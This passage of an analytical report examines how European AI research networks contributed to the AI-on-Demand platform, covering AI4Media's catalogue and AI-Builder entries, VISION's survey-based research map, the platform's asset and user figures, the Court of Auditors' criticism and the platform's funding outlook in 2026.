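VISION coordinated a joint map of European AI research and industry. Its team built a prototype website from a survey and a shared list of research topics and applications, and planned to integrate it with the AI-on-demand platform. The map could help a company find a research partner, or help two networks notice they were working on the same problem.

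### The five later networks and what continues in 2026

The start years of the five later networks come from VISION.

| Network | Start | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| ELSA | 2022 | Safe and secure AI |
| euROBIN | 2022 | Robotics |
| ELIAS | 2023 | AI for sustainability |
| dAIEDGE | 2023 | AI on local devices |
| ENFIELD | 2023 | Trustworthy and energy-efficient AI |

These networks filled some gaps left by the original four, notably robots and AI for local devices. ELSA also took up a subject close to ELISE's certificate. CORDIS lists "robustness guarantees and certification" as one of ELSA's three main challenges.

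In the call that led to ELIAS, dAIEDGE and ENFIELD, the Commission required applicants to plan specific tasks to align their work with the ICT-48 projects, according to CORDIS's *European Network of AI Excellence Centres*. Applicants also had to show how they would complement the earlier networks and cover subjects that ADRA had prioritised. ADRA's latest agenda at the time dated from 2020, before the networks had written anything together, so the networks' joint agenda could influence only later calls.

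ELSA and euROBIN helped write the first version of the joint agenda. The three newest networks began around the time it appeared, so they could take part only in the 2024 revision. The Commission attributes that revision to the networks of excellence as a group, and counts all nine networks as members of the group.

The later networks still write their own agendas. ELIAS published one in October 2025 with trustworthy AI for individuals as one of five main areas (ELIAS, 2025). Separate agendas make sense for networks with different subjects, but they mean the joint agenda has not become the single plan for European AI research.

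Some of the cooperation has outlasted the original grants. AIDA invited proposals for courses running into winter 2026. In November 2025, dAIEDGE (2025) announced the second edition of a joint newsletter covering all nine networks and VISION. VISION expected the later networks to continue the work until 2026 or 2027. According to CORDIS, the Commission's 2026 call for a successor AI research network requires the winning project to work closely with the existing networks and, during its first year, to invite other leading European laboratories to collaborate.

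## What did the networks put on the platform, and was it used?

AI4Media is the only network known to have published a full inventory of what it put on the AI-on-demand platform. By August 2024 it had contributed 196 catalogue entries and 51 items for AI-Builder. HumanE-AI-Net published results from its microprojects there, while the known contributions from ELISE and TAILOR are mainly documents and announcements. Some of AI4Media's partners connected the tools to their own media applications, but there is little evidence that outsiders used them. By its own later count, the platform had more than a million resources, most of which probably came from other websites.

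### Routes onto the platform

Some ways of adding material took much more work than others. Anyone with an EU Login, the standard account for EU websites, could submit a news item, event, course or open call.

A catalogue entry needed more detail. *Final version of the integration result with the AI-on-Demand Platform* (Becker, 2024) describes an entry as a text with web links, an image and standard fields for details such as the licence and research area. Moderators checked the entries. The Commission had wanted the platform to become a "quality label", but contributors could choose whether to add information about trustworthiness and data protection, so an entry might contain no evidence of quality.

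AI-Builder was the most demanding route for contributors. They had to put their software in a Docker container, a standard package that runs the same way on different computers, and write a formal description of its input and output data. Other users could then join components in a visual editor, which checked whether one component's output fitted the next one's input.

AI-Builder stored only descriptions and links. Owners kept their containers elsewhere and could restrict access or charge for them. Users could run a finished pipeline on their own computers or, with one click, in the AI-Lab Playground, an online service from a German regional AI programme. In August 2024 the Playground accepted only public containers and had no graphics processors, so it was poorly suited to heavy image and video processing.

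A research bundle puts the code, data, tutorials and other outputs of a small project on one page. The AI-on-Demand Platform's *Publishing your results as a Research Bundle* gives HumanE-AI-Net's microprojects as an example. It tells researchers to include actual results, not plans.

### From a catalogue entry to a broadcaster

Fraunhofer, a German research organisation and AI4Media partner, used most of these routes for its named-entity recogniser. This software finds names, such as those of people and places, in texts in several languages. Becker, who works at Fraunhofer, describes these steps:

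1. Fraunhofer published a catalogue entry for the recogniser.
2. AI4Media added four versions to AI-Builder, because different applications needed different inputs and outputs. One version takes a live transcript from a speech recogniser. Another takes ordinary text and returns a list of names with their types, positions and confidence scores.
3. The network built two public pipelines. One marks the names in a text, and the other does the same for live speech.
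4. Developers connected the version that returns a list to Concept Book, an application of the Italian public broadcaster RAI for searching many sources by theme.

A Fraunhofer researcher also presented the recogniser in an online lecture in October 2022.

The example shows that a component could get from a laboratory into a media application through AI-Builder. It is weaker evidence that the platform helped unconnected organisations find one another, because RAI was also an AI4Media partner and Fraunhofer could have sent it the container directly. Becker gives no figures for how often RAI's staff used the recogniser.

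Truly Media, a tool for checking online content, is a similar case. Users can send an audio file to an AI-Builder pipeline, which returns a transcript. Another pipeline extracts text from images. Truly Media belongs to the technology company ATC and the broadcaster Deutsche Welle, which both worked on AI4Media.

### What AI4Media contributed

AI4Media's 196 entries made up 31% of the 628 in the catalogue on 27 August 2024. Its target had been 30, or one for each partner. Becker lists all the entries in an appendix, which breaks down as follows:

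| Type of entry | Number |
|---|---|
| Lectures and apparent courses from Aristotle University of Thessaloniki | 65 |
| Machine-learning models | 51 |
| Software libraries | 25 |
| Docker containers | 21 |
| Datasets | 16 |
| Executable programs, notebooks, online services and another tutorial | 18 |

A third of the entries were therefore teaching material from one university. Forty are tutorials, nearly all with "Lecture" in the title, and "Digital Images" and "Digital Images and Videos" have separate entries. The other 25 are in the category "AI as a service", although titles such as "Machine Learning" and "Autonomous Cars" suggest courses. Anyone looking for working software in that category would have had to search through them.

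The total includes teaching material, which belongs on such a platform, so it is a poor measure of how much research software AI4Media shared. Without that material, the remaining 131 entries were still more than four times the target. Several deal directly with trustworthy AI, including a deepfake detection service, a method for estimating whether an algorithm is fair and software for anonymising faces in datasets.

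The 51 AI-Builder items were 35 single components and 16 pipelines, counting variants separately. The four versions of the named-entity recogniser count as four components, and two of the pipelines are the same music detector, which two people built separately to test whether they would get identical results. AI-Builder had 400 items in total. Becker attributes its growth since 2023 mainly to the ICT-49 projects, whose job was to add services to the platform.

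AI4Media also paid an outside company, Tech Wave Development of Romania, to build a pipeline called MindBugs Discovery. Under the terms, the pipeline had to be open source and combine machine learning with explicit reasoning, much as TAILOR's researchers recommended. It classifies a statement, finds the closest match in a database of known disinformation and shows which group of related claims the statement belongs to. Users can replace any of the pipeline's three components, for example to use their own data.

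The network also contributed news, events, AIDA courses and 42 online lectures called AI-Cafes, against a target of 30. The AI-Cafe mailing list had 565 subscribers, but Becker does not report how many people attended.

### HumanE-AI-Net, ELISE and TAILOR

In its first 18 months, HumanE-AI-Net set up a page on the AI-on-Demand Platform and published information and results from its microprojects there as research bundles, according to CORDIS. The platform had a 30-minute video tutorial showing the network's researchers how to do this. There is no known count of the bundles. The network had started nearly 70 microprojects by then, so there could have been dozens, but some projects may have been unfinished or had little to share.

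ELISE planned to do more on the platform than its final report describes. CORDIS lists an ELISE project report, due in February 2024, on "external implementations of 5 use cases" for the AI4EU platform, and another on presenting ELISE's challenges there. The final report, also on CORDIS, mentions the platform only as a place to find the network's research agenda. The use cases may well exist, but the network did not present them as a major result.

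ELISE put benchmark datasets and ready-to-use models on its storage cluster in Linz. This was a reasonable technical choice, since the platform's catalogue held only descriptions and links. But ELISE built the cluster for its own members, while the ICT-48 call required tools to be available to all. A catalogue entry would have helped outsiders only if they could access the cluster.

TAILOR used the platform to announce its roadmap and advertise its Connectivity Fund. Its page there has a heading for assets, but the number of assets is unknown. TAILOR worked mainly on the foundations of AI, which usually produces papers, and the catalogue had no category for them.

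These gaps do not prove that the other three networks contributed little. In August 2024 the catalogue had 432 entries with no link to AI4Media, and some probably came from those networks. But AI4EU, the ICT-49 projects and other contributors also supplied some of the 432, so the three networks must have averaged fewer than 144 each.

AI4Media had two clear advantages. It had a separate part of the project for platform work, with numerical targets, and its partner Fraunhofer had experience running the platform's servers. AI4Media's published objective did not include a commitment to the platform, but staff and targets seem to have mattered more than such commitments.

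### VISION's map

VISION's main contribution was its map of European AI research and industry. In October 2023, VISION's partner TNO, a Dutch research organisation, began surveying members of all nine networks about their research topics and areas of application. The team drew the list of topics from CLAIRE's categories, keywords from a major AI conference and suggestions from the networks.

*AI research & innovation ecosystem mapping* (Lazo, 2024) reports that TNO had 269 responses from 334 listed organisations by June 2024, a response rate of 80.5%. However, the totals count an organisation once for each network it belongs to. Without duplicates there were 228.

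| Networks | Responses | Listed organisations | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI4Media | 32 | 32 | 100% |
| ELISE | 32 | 33 | 97% |
| HumanE-AI-Net | 45 | 54 | 83% |
| TAILOR | 46 | 55 | 84% |
| The five later networks | 114 | 160 | 71% |

These are high rates for a voluntary survey, especially among the first four networks. But the map covered only network members, so a company looking for a partner would have missed many other laboratories.

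Lazo also listed seven similar efforts, including ELISE's catalogue of laboratories and a map by Adra-e. TNO, Adra-e's mapping team and the platform's team in Cork set up a joint group at ADRA to avoid ending up with "several concurrent mappings". The European Court of Auditors had just criticised this kind of duplication. The prototype was on TNO's site in June 2024, but the EIT, the EU's innovation institute, later described the mapping tool as part of the platform.

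### AI4Media runs the platform

When AI4EU ended on 31 December 2021, its successor, AI4Europe, was not ready. AI4Europe started six months later, on 1 July 2022, according to CORDIS and Aalto University's *An AI On-Demand Platform to Support Research Excellence in Europe*, though the platform's own press release gives June.

AI4Media filled this gap after an amendment to its grant agreement added the task. Becker reports that Fraunhofer hosted the website and AI4EU Experiments (later renamed AI-Builder), made backups, installed security updates and checked new components. It also chaired four meetings of the technical board that AI4EU had set up to coordinate development. The team also added features, including EU Login and the AI-Lab Playground.

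For six months one of the networks had to keep the platform running, which reversed the planned relationship between the two. The handover seems to have worked well, mostly because AI4Media happened to include a partner that could run the servers. The arrangement would have been unnecessary if AI4EU had set up the foundation it promised.

University College Cork then led AI4Europe, with 24 partners. In its first year, the project worked on a decentralised design for the platform, a common format for describing assets, and tools for searching and recommending them. It also planned a legal entity to keep the platform going after the grant.

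### From 89 assets to a million

Published figures suggest spectacular growth, but they measure different things:

| Date | Number | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2021 | 89 | Assets in AI4EU's catalogue |
| Spring 2024 | 193,510 | Assets available through the platform |
| August 2024 | 628 | Entries in the original catalogue |
| December 2025 | 1,022,256 | Resources "contributed" |

The problem is clearest in 2024, when the spring figure was about 300 times the August figure, although the catalogue had not shrunk in between. For the August figure, Becker counted entries that people had submitted to the original catalogue. The spring figure almost certainly includes records from outside sites.

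A new version of the platform gave users access to datasets and models from several other sites, according to the AI-on-Demand Platform. Becker names three: Hugging Face, a widely used site for sharing AI models and datasets; OpenML, a site for machine-learning data and experiments; and Zenodo, a general research archive. Software on the platform collects descriptions from these sites and adds them to a larger catalogue, so researchers who upload a model to Hugging Face can be listed on the platform without knowing the platform exists.

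There is no known breakdown of the million resources, but this process is the only plausible explanation for most of them. The AI-on-Demand Platform (2025) reported just over 2,000 users in 70 countries. If those users had contributed everything, they would have added about 500 resources each. The same press release credits a community in "more than 200 countries", which makes sense only if the community includes non-users, such as people who uploaded material to the other sites.

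Becker argues that AI4Media's work on these sites should also count as published on the platform. The network had 362 items on Zenodo, including 28 datasets and 11 pieces of software. At least eight items in Becker's Zenodo list are also in the original catalogue, so adding the two totals would count some work twice. Hugging Face and OpenML do not record which project produced an asset, so nobody can use them to measure how much each network shared.

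Collecting records automatically still lets people search several sites at once and saves researchers from describing the same dataset twice. It is probably a better policy than asking busy laboratories to fill in forms. But records collected this way are weak evidence of whether the networks contributed. People who already use Hugging Face also need another reason to visit the platform.

The user figure is the better guide to demand, and it is low. The four networks had roughly 200 partner organisations, so even if every user came from one of them, 2,000 users would be only about ten per organisation. AIDA's courses attracted more than 2,000 registrations in four years. It is unclear whether "users" means everyone who has ever registered or only people who visit regularly, and the count may leave out visitors who searched without an account. There are no known public figures for downloads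 or completed experiments.

The press release also lists 106 projects, 58 success stories and 302 "mapped organisations" that it describes as "actively integrating their work". If the organisations are those in VISION's map, many may have only answered the survey.

### The auditors' criticism and the Commission's reply

The European Court of Auditors wrote in its 2024 report on the EU's AI policy that EU-funded infrastructure such as testing facilities, data spaces and the platform had been "slow to get off the ground". It also wanted the Commission to do more to ensure that companies and others used the results of EU-funded AI research.

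In its reply, the European Commission cited the 193,510 assets as evidence that such a platform "is not built in one step" and becomes more attractive as it adds services. It also argued that the parts of its AI infrastructure were at different stages and would show their benefits over the coming months and years.

The Commission was right that a platform takes time to build. But the asset count does not address the auditors' criticism, because it measures how much material users could find, not whether they used it. The Commission also wrote that its AI infrastructures were fully operational "as of March 2024", more than five years after AI4EU began, which tends to support the charge of slowness. AI4EU had set out in 2019 to build a gateway where European researchers could share tools and data, but in a separate article about the platform, the Commission conceded that until recently there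 had been "no widely used common gateway" for this.

National governments were more positive. In its conclusions on the auditors' report, the Council of the EU (2024) welcomed the Commission's funding for the platform and asked the auditors to consider newer initiatives in a follow-up.

### The platform in late 2026

DeployAI is now the main project behind the platform. Fraunhofer coordinates it, with 28 partners in 13 countries. Its budget is about three times AI4Europe's and larger than AI4EU's.

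The AI-on-Demand Platform (2025) announced in June 2025 that it was expanding its services for industry. It now has two entrances, one for research and one for industry and the public sector. DeployAI's focus on companies and public bodies is close to the Commission's original plan for AI4EU. But now that AI4Europe has ended, this focus could leave less attention for the researchers who were supposed to supply the content.

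The tools have improved since the networks used them. The Research and Innovation AI Lab (RAIL) lets users run experiments online with access to high-performance computers, which the AI-Lab Playground lacked in 2024. The European Commission's example is an imaginary farming startup that finds satellite and soil data on the platform, builds a prediction model in AI-Builder and tests it in RAIL. Such use would be much closer than a catalogue of links to the "backbone" described in the ICT-48 call.

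The platform's long-term funding remains uncertain. There were earlier plans for a foundation and a legal entity, but in December 2025 the platform's team still described long-term sustainability as work for the next phase. If DeployAI doesn't find a solution by the end of 2027, the platform will need another grant.
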